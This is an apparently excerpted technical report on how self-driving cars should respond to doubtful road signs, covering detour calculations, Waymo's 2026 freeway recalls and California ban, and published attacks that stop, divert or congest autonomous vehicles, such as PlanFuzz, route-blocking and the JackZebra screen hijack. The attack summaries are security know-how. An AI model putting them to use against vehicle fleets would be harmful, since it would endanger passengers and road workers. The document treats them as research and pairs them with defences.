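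If the doubtful sign is beyond the last junction, for example 600 metres further along the road, where another car reported it, the car can drive on while the check runs. Suppose turning back would add 3 minutes to the 4-minute detour, and let *q* be the probability that the detour is needed. Driving on then adds 7*q* minutes to the trip on average, waiting at the junction adds 0.5 + 4*q* minutes, and taking the detour immediately adds 4 minutes.

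| Chance that the sign is genuine | Best choice at the last junction |
|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Drive on during the check |
| 17% to 87.5% | Wait for the answer |
| Above 87.5% | Take the detour |

This works only if the car can turn round. If the road beyond the junction is a narrow one-way street, someone may have to come and fetch the car. If that takes an hour, driving on is best only when *q* is below about 0.9%. So before it passes the junction, the car should work out whether it can get back.

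### When the detour is the more dangerous road

Unlike the direct road, a detour is equally dangerous whether or not the sign is genuine, so it can be the worse choice when the sign is probably fake. Suppose the car cannot check the sign and the only detour at B is the crossing into the setting sun, which scores 6. At *q* = 1%, ignoring the sign scores 5, so driving on is better. If the car could instead take the quiet streets through C, which score 4, the detour would be better.

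A more dangerous detour also makes a check more valuable. With a detour score of 6, a half-minute check is worthwhile for *q* up to 92%, instead of 87.5%. The car should then stop at the line more readily, if stopping there is safe.

If both routes are dangerous, the car needs a third option, such as ending the trip nearby. Suppose the detour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash, which gives it a score of 34, and ending the trip delays the passenger by 20 minutes. The car should check the sign if it can, and end the trip if the sign is genuine. With this option, the planner would end the trip whenever *q* exceeded 4% and never take the detour, which it would otherwise choose whenever *q* exceeded 6.8%.

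A planner also has to score the danger at the time of the trip. The fast road in the example is a poor detour at sunset but perhaps a good one at noon. In the Motional patent, the planner checks whether a route is viable at a given time for the particular vehicle's sensors and software. It drops the routes that the vehicle cannot travel safely, then chooses the best of the rest. This is stricter than a score, because an unsafe route stays excluded no matter how much time it would save.

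### Patented designs, and a missing system

Other patents cover further parts of the procedure. They describe designs the companies claim as inventions, but they are not evidence that any car on the road uses the designs, and they give no measured results.

*Systems and Methods for Safe Route Planning for a Vehicle* (Xiang and Hou, 2020), a patent application from the ride-hailing company DiDi, proposes calculating alternative routes in advance. The planner gives each junction on the route a weight, which can depend on the junction's size, and uses past events and current traffic to estimate the probability of an "exception event" there. If the weight or the probability is high enough, the planner prepares a route that avoids the junction and sends it to the car, which can then switch at once. Xiang and Hou argue that waiting for a new route can be unsafe or make the car miss the best turning.

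This would work well for a doubtful sign, because the last junction may be only seconds away. The application lists events such as sudden closures, blocked lanes, passing trains, emergency vehicles and flooding, but not a sign that the car distrusts. A stored route may itself depend on that sign, so the car would still have to check for this before switching.

*Autonomous vehicle route planning* (Urano, Ichikawa and Ueno, 2021), a Toyota Research Institute patent, describes a planner that checks routes for "stall factors", which are conditions that might leave a car stuck. They include bad weather, a weak mobile signal, a low battery, and missing or outdated map data. If a route has a stall factor and the car will be empty or have no passenger who can drive it, the planner looks for another route. If that route has a stall factor too, the planner can choose a nearby destination or cancel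 the booking. Outdated map data is the factor most similar to a doubtful sign, since a car with an old map has less to check signs against. But the planner looks for stall factors before the trip starts, and a car usually encounters a doubtful sign on the way.

As of October 2026, no published system appears to reroute a vehicle because a traffic sign cannot be trusted. The closest research concerns other kinds of trust. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) plans routes based on how much the driver trusts the car, since a distrustful driver is more likely to take over. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (2026) examines false route guidance and connected vehicles' trust in it.

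*Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) comes closest to connecting detection with route planning. It concerns teams of robots, some of which may report false positions, and adjusts later planning according to an estimate of how far each robot can be trusted. Its review of earlier work on false positions finds the same gap as with signs. Researchers typically treat detection and planning as "separate problems", so the route planner doesn't use the detector's results.

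## Keeping a fleet off roads where signs are missed: Waymo in 2026

Waymo has used rerouting as a safety measure for its whole fleet at once, rather than for one car at a doubtful sign. In 2026 it twice took its driverless cars off every U.S. freeway after some had driven past closure signs or into closed lanes. The cars missed or misjudged real closures, and nothing in Waymo's account suggests that anyone had tampered with the signs or cones, so these cases provide little evidence about spoofed signs.

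The methods in the last section let a car plan around a doubtful sign only if it has detected the sign. If cars have been missing signs altogether on some roads, the company can keep its whole fleet off those roads.

### From Phoenix to the June recall

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall*. Construction zones were already a known weakness. In 2024, NHTSA, the U.S. road safety regulator, had identified cases of Waymo cars driving into them.

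NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in June and amended on 2 July, gives the most reliable dates for what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car passes a ramp closure sign in Phoenix and enters planned freeway works |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee starts reviewing the cases, and then restricts freeway driving |
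| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee meets and restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo starts updating the software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving starts to resume |
| 29 June | Every affected car has the update |

Press reports give different start dates for the freeway restriction because there were two restrictions. American Bazaar (2026) says that the April restriction covered only Phoenix and that Waymo suspended all freeway driving the day after the Bay Area entries. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) quotes Waymo telling Reuters in June that it had restricted freeway operations "last month", which fits the second restriction. The recall report confirms both but does not say how large an area the first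 one covered.

The end date is less clear. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return of freeway rides on 29 July, more than a month after the date in the recall report. Waymo may have first sent cars back to freeways with no paying passengers, but the report doesn't explain the gap.

The recall covered 3,871 cars, which were all the cars with Waymo's fifth-generation software that could drive on freeways without a driver. The 13 entries are a minimum, since the committee also considered "other events" that the report does not describe. The report also doesn't give the number of closures that the cars handled correctly, so nobody outside the company can calculate an error rate from the 13 entries.

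### Missing a closure and choosing to enter one

In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the ramp closure signs. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones marking an adjacent closed lane. Waymo says that in the Bay Area cases the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards.

If a car doesn't recognise the cones, it needs better perception. But better perception won't help if the car recognises them and still steers into the closed lane, for example to avoid a vehicle merging too closely. In that case, the behaviour planner has ranked the dangers wrongly.

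Waymo's update improved the recognition of freeway construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may already be inside one. This is a useful fallback when a car misses a sign, because it can still detect cones, workers and machinery. At the same time, Waymo introduced measures to keep cars out of planned construction zones and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

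Passenger Elliot Slade told CBS that his Waymo sped up among construction signs and flashing lights on the way from San Mateo to San Francisco in May, and that police chased it. The car eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

According to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, Carnegie Mellon safety researcher Philip Koopman thinks Waymo's cars have had trouble with details such as a gap between two cones because the company moved to "end-to-end" AI, which learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. Waymo did not give this cause in its recall report. If Koopman is right, each fix may work only for the layouts in the new training examples.

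### The November ban

The problem continued after the update. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an aggregator's summary of Waymo's next freeway recall (26E086), lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. It counts 4,488 recalled cars across fifth- and sixth-generation software. Clubic, also drawing on the recall document, gives matching figures and adds that the last three incidents came three days after Waymo had adjusted the cars' operating area to reduce this risk.

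The incident that drew the most attention was on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break. Hogan explains that in a traffic break, patrol cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that someone can clear debris ahead. A car that gets past them reaches a stretch of road that workers or police believe is empty. No sign marks the break, so a driverless car has to recognise it from the behaviour of the patrol cars.

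The day before, three Waymo cars had entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Potter (2026), *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, cited both incidents when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the department called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the Burlingame entry had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions".

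The order became public on 17 November, when Waymo said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) describes the order as covering both commercial service and driverless testing, with no end date. The order relies on rules the DMV adopted on 28 April, which allow the department to restrict part of a company's operations. Waymo's taxis could still operate on ordinary streets. In 2023, by contrast, the department suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits after the San Francisco dragging incident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023).

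Waymo filed the freeway recall on 19 November. Reuters reported the next day that the company was still working on a remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The cars were still off the freeways on 30 November, when Planetizen published *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

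### An officer the car forgot

On 19 November Waymo also filed a recall (26E087) about junctions where a person directs traffic. AutoSpies describes the 8 May crash that led to it. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and the junction looked clear. The car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

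Many production cars keep a speed limit in memory after losing sight of the sign, and this car needed to do the same with an officer's signal. That is harder to program because an officer can cancel a signal while a lorry blocks the car's view, whereas a sign's rule still applies. The safer design is the one suggested earlier for damaged signs, in which the car applies a stricter rule at once and relaxes it only on fresh evidence. The car would then have waited until it saw the officer again or remote staff confirmed that the officer had gone.

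### How fast a restriction can work

The main advantage of a route restriction is that a company can apply it quickly. It can close roads to its own cars before engineers have found the cause of a fault, written a fix and tested it.

| Problem | Latest reported event | Restriction | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp closures, Phoenix | 19 April | Review began 20 April | Part of the June update |
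| Closed lanes, Bay Area | 18 May | 19 May | 16 to 29 June |
| Flooded roads | 20 April | Same day | Still in development on 11 May |
| Closed lanes, autumn | 9 November | Area adjusted 6 November, all freeways by 17 November | Not ready on 20 November |
| Officer directing traffic | 8 May | None reported | Mid-September to 6 November |

After the Bay Area entries, the restriction took one day and the software took four to six weeks. Waymo responded faster when one of its empty cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio on 20 April (The Next Web, *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road*, 2026). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect was that a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and a letter from NHTSA (2026) states that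 every affected car had received those changes by the date of the incident.

In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The first set of limits had apparently been too narrow, as it would be for closed lanes in November.

The slow part of restricting a fleet is deciding to do it. The first of the autumn incidents was in early October, but Waymo did not adjust the operating area until 6 November, and all U.S. freeways were off limits only after the DMV stepped in. By then, 11 incidents had occurred. Each restriction loses the company business, so it has a reason to start with the smallest one that might work.

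### Knowing where the closures are

Banning every freeway requires no information about roadworks. Anything narrower requires a list of closures, with the right places and times.

The Phoenix works were "pre-planned", and if Waymo's route planner had been given that information and had treated the ramps as closed, the cars would not have needed to read the signs. But a list of planned closures leaves out a crew that starts an hour early or an officer who stops traffic to pick up a ladder. The highway patrol did not communicate with Waymo about the traffic break on Interstate 280, according to Freedom Bunker.

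Lane closures raise another difficulty because a route planner usually treats a stretch of road as either open or closed. In the Bay Area, some lanes were closed while others carried traffic. Waymo can keep its cars off the whole stretch when one lane is closed, or let them use it and rely on their cameras to find the cones.

If Waymo's cars met 1,000 freeway closures in a month and recognised 99% of them, they would enter the other 10. If a list covered 90% of closures and the planner avoided those, the cars would meet only 100 and enter one. This assumes that unlisted closures are as easy to recognise as listed ones, but they are probably harder, because a hurried crew puts out fewer signs and cones. If the cars recognised only 95% of the unlisted closures, they would enter five, so the list would prevent half of the entries instead of 90%.

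The three entries on 9 November fit this pattern, though the public accounts don't include their locations or exactly what Waymo had changed three days earlier. The closures may have been outside the area Waymo had restricted, or missing from its data. The earlier rate of eight incidents in 37 days would produce about 0.6 in three days. Three is well above that, but the adjustment didn't necessarily make matters worse, because several cars can make the same mistake at one closure.

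The entries tend to come in groups. Of the 24 in the two freeway recalls, 15 happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. If cars that entered on the same day met the same closure, the company could have prevented most of these 15 by closing that stretch to the fleet after the first entry. It would need to notice that entry within minutes, which is another reason for a car to detect that it is inside a construction zone. The company could record such a closure without a list from a road authority, and the record could expire when the works end.

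California also lets local emergency officials alert companies directly by declaring a temporary "do not enter" zone, which driverless cars must leave and stay out of until the incident is over, according to Sierra Daily News. Companies must clear their cars from an active emergency zone within two minutes of an order, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. These alerts can keep cars out of a closed area without relying on a camera to read a sign. They suit a fire or a standoff better than a traffic break, which moves along the freeway and may be over before officials can map a zone.

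### What riders lose

Waymo offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, so the November pause made trips longer there and changed nothing in its other cities. Riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained about slow trips across the city even before freeway service began, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. A 20-kilometre trip takes 12 minutes at 100 km/h and 34 minutes at an average of 35 km/h. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that the ban could also affect how Waymo's fares compare with Uber's or Lyft's.

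Airport trips are affected most. Koopman told The New York Times that they are "a huge fraction of the value" Waymo can unlock, and that reaching San Francisco's airport on surface streets is possible but "not a lot of fun" (quoted in WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026).

Waymo says it provides over half a million trips a week. As an illustration, if one in ten of those trips would have used a freeway and now takes 10 minutes longer, riders lose about 500,000 minutes a week. If the ban prevents incidents at the autumn rate of about 1.9 a week, riders lose roughly 260,000 minutes for each incident prevented.

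That is nearly nine times the 30,000 minutes assigned to an ordinary crash in the earlier detour example, so by that measure the ban would not be worthwhile even if every entry ended in an ordinary crash. But a car that hits a road worker at freeway speed will probably kill them. If we value a death at $13 million and a rider's time at $20 an hour, a death is equivalent to 39 million minutes of rider time, and the ban is worthwhile if one entry in 150 would have killed someone. Eleven incidents without a collision cannot rule that out, because at that risk 11 entries would pass without a death about 93% of the time.

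A narrower restriction, avoiding only the stretches with listed works, would probably delay riders much less. If it affected one freeway trip in 20, riders would lose 25,000 minutes a week. If it also prevented nine in ten entries, riders would lose about 14,000 minutes for each entry prevented. This is a good reason to try the narrow version first, provided the list is good enough and someone checks quickly whether entries have stopped.

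The calculation leaves out the danger of the replacement trips. City streets have more junctions, pedestrians and signs than freeways, and a rider who gives up on Waymo may take a taxi with a human driver. But city speeds are lower, so a car that cannot interpret a situation has more time to respond. At 70 mph a car needs about 195 metres for an ordinary stop, and it covers about 156 metres in the five seconds that remote staff might need to answer. Andrew Hawkins, The Verge's transport editor, gives this delay as a reason freeways are difficult for driverless cars in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026).

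### Waymo's defence and its critics

Waymo stresses that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane events and that it restricted freeway driving outside California without being ordered to. It described the two November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Potter quotes it calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and reports its claim that it has 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

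The crash figures do not refute the DMV's complaint, because they cover all of Waymo's driverless trips, and the freeway service had operated for less than a year, with a long pause in the middle. A fleet can have an excellent overall record and still be dangerous to people working in a closed lane. It is also hard to accept the description "isolated" after two recalls for the same kind of mistake.

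The Next Web argued in June that construction zones are a daily feature of American freeways, so a service that could not reliably detect them was not ready. The November incidents strengthened that argument. Koopman welcomed the order as firmer than regulators' earlier actions. The Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, want California to revoke Waymo's licence, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026). Hawkins hopes that the ban is a minor blip. A freeway ban fits the incidents that the DMV cited, all of which happened on freeways. It does not address Waymo cars that pass stopped school buses or enter flooded streets, and those failures also support the case for a wider restriction.

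To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. It is still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, but ordinary test driving would take a long time to provide this evidence. The fleet had an incident about every 3.6 days in the autumn, so a test group that drove a tenth as much would expect one every 36 days. That group would need about 109 days without an incident to show, with 95% confidence, that the new software is better than the old. Deliberately driving through known construction zones would be much quicker, but it would mostly test planned closures, which the cars could avoid anyway with a good list.

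## How attackers can exploit rerouting and cautious driving

Waymo's cars failed to respect real closures in its freeway incidents, but a car can also obey a fake closure. Most of the rules suggested so far tell a car to obey a doubtful sign, or to stay out of a street until another source confirms that it is open. These rules work well when mud or a branch causes the doubt, because such obstructions occur regardless of how cars respond. An attacker, however, can choose the sign, place and time to get the response they want.

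Predictable responses make rerouting and cautious driving easier to exploit. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so a dubious closure sign that turns one away will probably turn away the rest, whereas some human drivers would turn away and others would drive past it.

An attacker may want to stop vehicles, divert them to a chosen place or congest a whole network. Researchers have studied all three aims, but only one of the main studies used road signs, and it surveyed human drivers. The others used harmless objects beside the road, blocked streets, a screen on the back of a car, and false traffic data. They are evidence of what happens once a planner accepts a false input, but they don't measure how often a planner would accept a fake sign.

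### Stopping vehicles

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for flaws that make a behaviour planner too cautious. They call these "semantic denial-of-service" flaws, after the internet attacks that make a website unavailable. They assumed the attacker could only leave ordinary objects near the road, or walk or drive there normally, and could not tamper with the car's sensors or software. They excluded obstacles directly in the car's path, since stopping for those is correct.

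To distinguish caution from excessive caution, the team used ordinary driving norms to define conditions under which a car should continue its manoeuvre. For example, a car should not stop for a box that lies entirely off the road. Their testing tool, PlanFuzz, generated objects that met these conditions, measured how close the planner came to changing its decision, and varied the most promising cases. If the planner still gave up the manoeuvre, the team had found a flaw.

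Tests of three planners from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source self-driving systems, found nine new flaws across eight driving scenarios. Eight can prevent a car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently, and the ninth can cause an emergency stop. In case studies that used simulation and sensor recordings from real vehicles, cardboard boxes or parked bicycles beside the road made cars stop permanently on an empty road or at an empty junction. In another case, a car gave up a lane change it needed because a vehicle was following it.

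One of the flaws came from the fixed safety margin that Apollo's planner added around every stationary object, including objects outside the lane. The planner then checked whether the remaining width was enough for the car, so objects near the lane's edge could make it treat an empty lane as blocked. A smaller margin at low speed would probably fix this flaw, but the car would pass closer to objects.

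The study covers open-source planners from 2022 and no commercial robotaxis. PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code, and it targets planners that follow rules written by engineers, so the results may not apply to software that learns to drive from examples.

Overcautious stops do happen on real roads, however. Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo car that got stuck for more than 10 minutes near traffic cones that were not blocking the road. The car's display showed its surroundings correctly, so they suspect the planner was at fault but cannot be certain. The car asked remote staff for help twice, which made the problem worse, and a road assistance team eventually had to come. Ordinary drivers have exploited the same caution without planning to, by not letting a Waymo car pull away from a stop sign.

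A false sign could stop a car in a similar way. A fake stop sign delays the car only a few seconds, but a fake closure on a street with no other exit could hold it until remote staff answer. Wan and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose the worst place, such as a motorway ramp or the road outside a fire station. They suggest the attacker might be a rival company trying to damage a service's reputation, or someone with political or financial reasons to cause a traffic jam. These motives are guesses, since the study tested software and did not investigate incidents.

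Qi Alfred Chen, one of the researchers, said in a university statement reprinted by the trade publication Carrier Management that vehicles cannot tell whether an object was left by accident or on purpose. The same is true of signs, so the car's response has to be safe in both cases. If the car never waits in a junction or outside a fire station, as suggested earlier, an attacker can only make it stop in less harmful places.

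### Diverting vehicles to a chosen place

Route planners usually choose the fastest route, so an attacker who can block the faster routes can choose which one a vehicle takes. In *Alternative Route-Based Attacks in Metropolitan Traffic Systems*, La Fontaine, Muralidhar and colleagues calculated how many streets an attacker would have to block to force a vehicle onto a particular slower route. They modelled the streets of Boston, San Francisco, Chicago and Los Angeles as graphs, with trips from random junctions to hospitals. The attacker's target was the hundredth-best route.

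On average, blocking about four stretches of road was enough. The most practical of the four algorithms found them in 3 to 23 seconds on average. Physically blocking a street takes vehicles. In San Francisco, averaged over the algorithms, the attacker had to close 4.4 stretches of road with a total width of about nine cars. A false closure sign needs no vehicles, but it only works on cars that treat it as real.

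The model leaves out traffic, and the vehicle is given all the closures at the start. A real car would find them one at a time, partway along each route, and might end up somewhere else. The attacker also has to know where the trip begins and ends, which is much easier for a regular delivery run than for a taxi ride. If the car asks for help after two doubtful closures, as suggested earlier, an attack that needs four would probably fail halfway.

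*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes JackZebra, an attack that diverts cars without closing any road. A car drives in front of the victim with a screen on its back. The screen shows patterns that bias the victim's steering, and the attacker's software changes the pattern as the victim responds. The targets were two research systems, SimLingo and TCP, which plan a driving path mainly from camera images but also receive navigation commands and satellite positions.

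The driving simulator tests used 39 false routes. A hijack counted as successful if the victim came within about 6 metres of the attacker's chosen destination before a time limit of about 10 minutes.

| Junctions on the false route | SimLingo hijacked | TCP hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| All routes | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

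The attack succeeded less often on longer routes, where the victim car had more chances to return to its own route. Sun and colleagues attribute most failures to external factors such as narrow roads, traffic lights that separated the two cars, and simulator crashes. Heavy rain and a low sun also weakened the attack.

A passenger might not notice anything wrong. The hijacked cars ran no red lights and braked hard less often than cars driving the same roads normally. At two of five stop signs, the hijacked car stopped behind the lead car but did not stop again at the line, a mistake many human drivers also make.

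The team also tried a defence that smooths suspicious areas of each camera image. It cut successful hijacks from 13 of 14 routes to 9, but this drop overstates its value. One of the five failed hijacks had also failed without the defence, and in the other four the victim covered 98% to 99% of the false route before drifting off it. A passenger would still have ended up close to where the attacker wanted.

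The physical tests were much more limited. They used small model cars indoors, with a phone as the screen, and the victim car was instructed only to go straight. The patterns steered it left and right, but the tests don't show whether the attack would work outdoors against a full-size car following a route. A robotaxi that also locates itself on a detailed map would have more ways to detect the deviation.

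### Congesting a network

An attacker can cause congestion without targeting anyone in particular. If a fake closure adds 4 minutes to the trips of 1,000 cars a day, the daily delay is about 67 vehicle-hours. That is more than the 53 hours that Waymo reported for its stalled cars in the San Francisco blackout, but there may be few complaints because no passenger loses more than 4 minutes. If the diverted cars also slow 5,000 other vehicles by 30 seconds each, they add another 42 vehicle-hours.

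*The Impact of Potentially Realistic Fabricated Road Sign Messages on Route Change* (2022), a Virginia Tech study, asked 4,706 licensed U.S. drivers how they would respond to three messages on an electronic road sign. The messages announced heavy traffic after an accident, a closure due to police activity, and a storm with flooding expected soon. Drivers rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to change route and to change speed.

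Answers varied with the message and with drivers' attitudes and socioeconomic circumstances. People who were more likely to change route were also more likely to slow down, so a false message could divert some drivers and delay those who stay. The survey measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do on the road. It also did not directly study self-driving cars.

False information can also reach cars through navigation services. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* simulates 200 days of traffic on the 24-junction Sioux Falls test network. From day 51 to day 100, an attacker makes every route that uses any of ten central roads look faster than it is. Drivers rely on the guidance to different degrees, and connected and autonomous vehicles rely on it most. Their trust in the guidance stays constant in one version of the model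 and falls in the other when the average error exceeds six minutes.

| How much the guidance understates travel time | Extra total travel time, trust fixed | Extra total travel time, trust can fall |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 70% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 65.3% | 5.6% |

When drivers can lose trust in the guidance, the smallest error, 30%, does the most harm because it stays within their tolerance and they keep following the guidance. Larger errors make them stop, although the 100% error still raised total travel time by about 54% at the peak, before trust collapsed. An attacker who wanted lasting congestion would therefore keep the errors small. A fake closure that adds 4 minutes would also fall below a six-minute tolerance.

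The choice of roads also mattered, since false guidance about ten random roads had no measurable effect. Connected vehicles made the network more vulnerable. With trust fixed and a 70% falsehood, extra travel time rose from 29.0% with no connected vehicles to 66.5% when all vehicles were connected. When trust could fall, it rose only from 2.5% to 5.3%.

Traffic recovered immediately after the strongest attack, but drivers' trust in the guidance took about 77 days to return, and until then they discounted it even when it was accurate. A fleet that similarly learned to distrust a road authority's closure data might miss real closures for weeks.

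These numbers are only a rough guide. The trust settings are illustrative, the model leaves out detection by the navigation company, and effects were smaller on a larger network, where a 70% falsehood added 14.5% with trust fixed. The paper cites earlier researchers who have already used fabricated GPS traces to create phantom congestion in the navigation app Waze.

In the first model in *Securing Intelligent Transportation Systems against Spoofing Attacks* (Jin and Xie, 2021), an operator sends each arriving vehicle to the shortest of several queues, but faults or an attacker send some to the wrong one. A road's queue grows without limit if the share of all vehicles sent there by mistake reaches the road's capacity divided by the total arrival rate. For example, if 50 cars arrive each minute and one road can handle 20, its queue grows without limit once 40% of all cars are sent there by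 mistake.

Protecting each instruction costs money, so the operator must choose when to do it. When the queues are equal, sending a car to the wrong one does no harm, so protecting the instruction wastes money. Protection becomes more worthwhile as the queues become more unequal.

In the second model, an attacker adds phantom vehicles to the demand data, so the operator plans routes for traffic that doesn't exist. To defend against this, the operator works out which true demands could have produced the data, then picks the routing with the best worst-case performance across them. The assumptions favour the operator, who knows how much phantom traffic the attacker can create, while the attacker expects no defence.

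The examples are small, and Jin and Xie call their network results preliminary. A follow-up, *Cost-aware Defense for Parallel Server Systems against Reliability and Security Failures* (2023), leaves general networks and faster algorithms for large numbers of queues to future work. Planning for the worst plausible case also applies to signs, but neither work shows that it is practical for a city.

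### Defences and what they cost

None of these studies tested a defence against false signs, so the entries below are judgments.

| Defence | Against stopping | Against diverting | Against congestion | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among good routes | No | Partly | Partly | Slightly longer trips |
| Limit on what one unverified sign can change | Partly | Partly | Yes | Later warning of real closures |
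| Comparison with the intended route | No | Yes | No | False alarms at roadworks |
| Shared reports weighted by trust | No | Partly | Partly | Slower confirmation of real changes |
| Human review of clustered alarms | Partly | Partly | Yes | Staff time |

Figures from La Fontaine and colleagues suggest that a car could choose its route at random with little delay. Their hundredth-best route took 1.6% longer than the best in Chicago, 4.2% longer in San Francisco and 7.9% longer in Boston. That adds 19 to 95 seconds to a 20-minute trip, and the average delay would be smaller if the car picked at random from the hundred best routes. To force the car onto a chosen route, an attacker would then have to block the slightly slower alternatives as well as the faster ones.

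Choosing a route at random from the best hundred may not help much, because those routes may differ by only a block or two. If they all cross the same bridge, one false closure there diverts every car. Routes that share few roads would be safer against this attack but longer. The car should also choose at random only once per trip, from routes that are safe enough.

**Limits on one sign.** A company could let an unverified closure sign divert only the cars that see it, and leave the shared map and other cars' routes unchanged until someone has reviewed the sign. Suppose 1,000 cars a day would use the road from B to T in the earlier routing example. If the company shares the first report at once, every car turns off early, at A, and loses 2 minutes, or 2,000 minutes in total.

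If the company waits until 50 cars have reached the sign before sharing the report, those cars lose 4 minutes each, or 200 minutes in total. If the sign is fake and the reviewer clears it, no other cars lose time, and the total is 1,800 minutes less than if the company had shared the report immediately. If the sign is genuine, the other 950 cars lose 2 minutes each, which brings the total to 2,100 minutes, 100 more than with immediate sharing.

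Waiting is therefore better if the chance that the sign is fake exceeds 100/1,900, or about 5%. In the earlier example, a sign that the detector had flagged and the map contradicted had a 31% chance of being fake, so waiting is better. A flagged sign with no map to compare had about a 1% chance, so waiting is not. If the review comes after five cars instead of 50, the threshold falls to about 0.5%, and waiting is better for both signs. The calculation leaves out the reviewer's time and mistakes. Cars that see the sign stay out even during the wait, so the delay sends nobody into a real closure.

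Sun and colleagues call for defences that check a car's progress over a long distance against its map, satellite position and motion sensors. A route planner that recalculates after every missed turn can hide a hijack, because each new route starts from the car's current position. The car therefore has to keep its original route and count how often it leaves that route without a reason.

Suppose a car misses its planned turn at 1% of junctions for ordinary reasons, such as a blocked lane. For a fleet with half a million trips a week and 20 junctions per trip, an alarm after two misses in a row would sound about 950 times a week, or roughly six times an hour. Remote staff could probably handle that. An alarm after three in a row would sound only about nine times a week, but it would not catch a hijack that took only one or two junctions. Roadworks often block several turns in a row, so the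 real number of false alarms would be higher.

This check does not catch diversions caused by fake signs, because the car has recorded a reason for leaving its route. Unverified signs must also count towards the alarm.

When cars share sign reports, a fake sign can end up on the whole fleet's map. If the sign is a closure, cars that have never been near it then avoid the road. If someone takes the sign down the next day, no car drives there to notice, so the false closure stays on the map until it expires or the company sends a car to look.

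Vehicles can also send the server false reports, which it can counter by weighting each report by how much it trusts the sender. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* combines a check on each vehicle's reported position with a check on its behavior, such as whether it completes its pickups. The second check is necessary because an attacker can keep the false positions close enough to the truth to pass the first. The system drops vehicles it classifies as adversarial from later planning. In simulations with San Francisco taxi demand, undetected attackers could make a planner that looks several steps ahead do worse than the simpler method it was meant to improve.

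A car that accepts a fake sign as real reports its position accurately and completes its pickups, so it would keep a high trust score. The server therefore still needs the independent source suggested earlier, which makes it slower to confirm a genuine closure.

**Clustered alarms.** Several doubtful closure signs in one district within an hour deserve human review, because mud seldom makes a sign look like a closure. Software can help by running ordinary route searches with and without the unverified closures. The reviewer should look first at closures that together push most traffic onto one street or cut off a hospital.

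Most clusters will have innocent causes, such as roadworks or snow. An attacker could also raise many alarms to keep the staff busy, much as requests from its cars overwhelmed Waymo's staff during the blackout. Ranking clusters by the delay they could cause, instead of by time of arrival, would make this harder, because staff would check one fake sign on a main road before a dozen on quiet streets.

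## Testing whether the fallback is safe, and what the law requires

Every defence in the last section has a drawback, such as longer trips or later warning of real closures. The regulator, insurer or company safety board that approves the finished system has to judge whether it prevents more harm than it causes. Most published tests measure how well software recognises signs, which is only a small part of what the approver needs to know.

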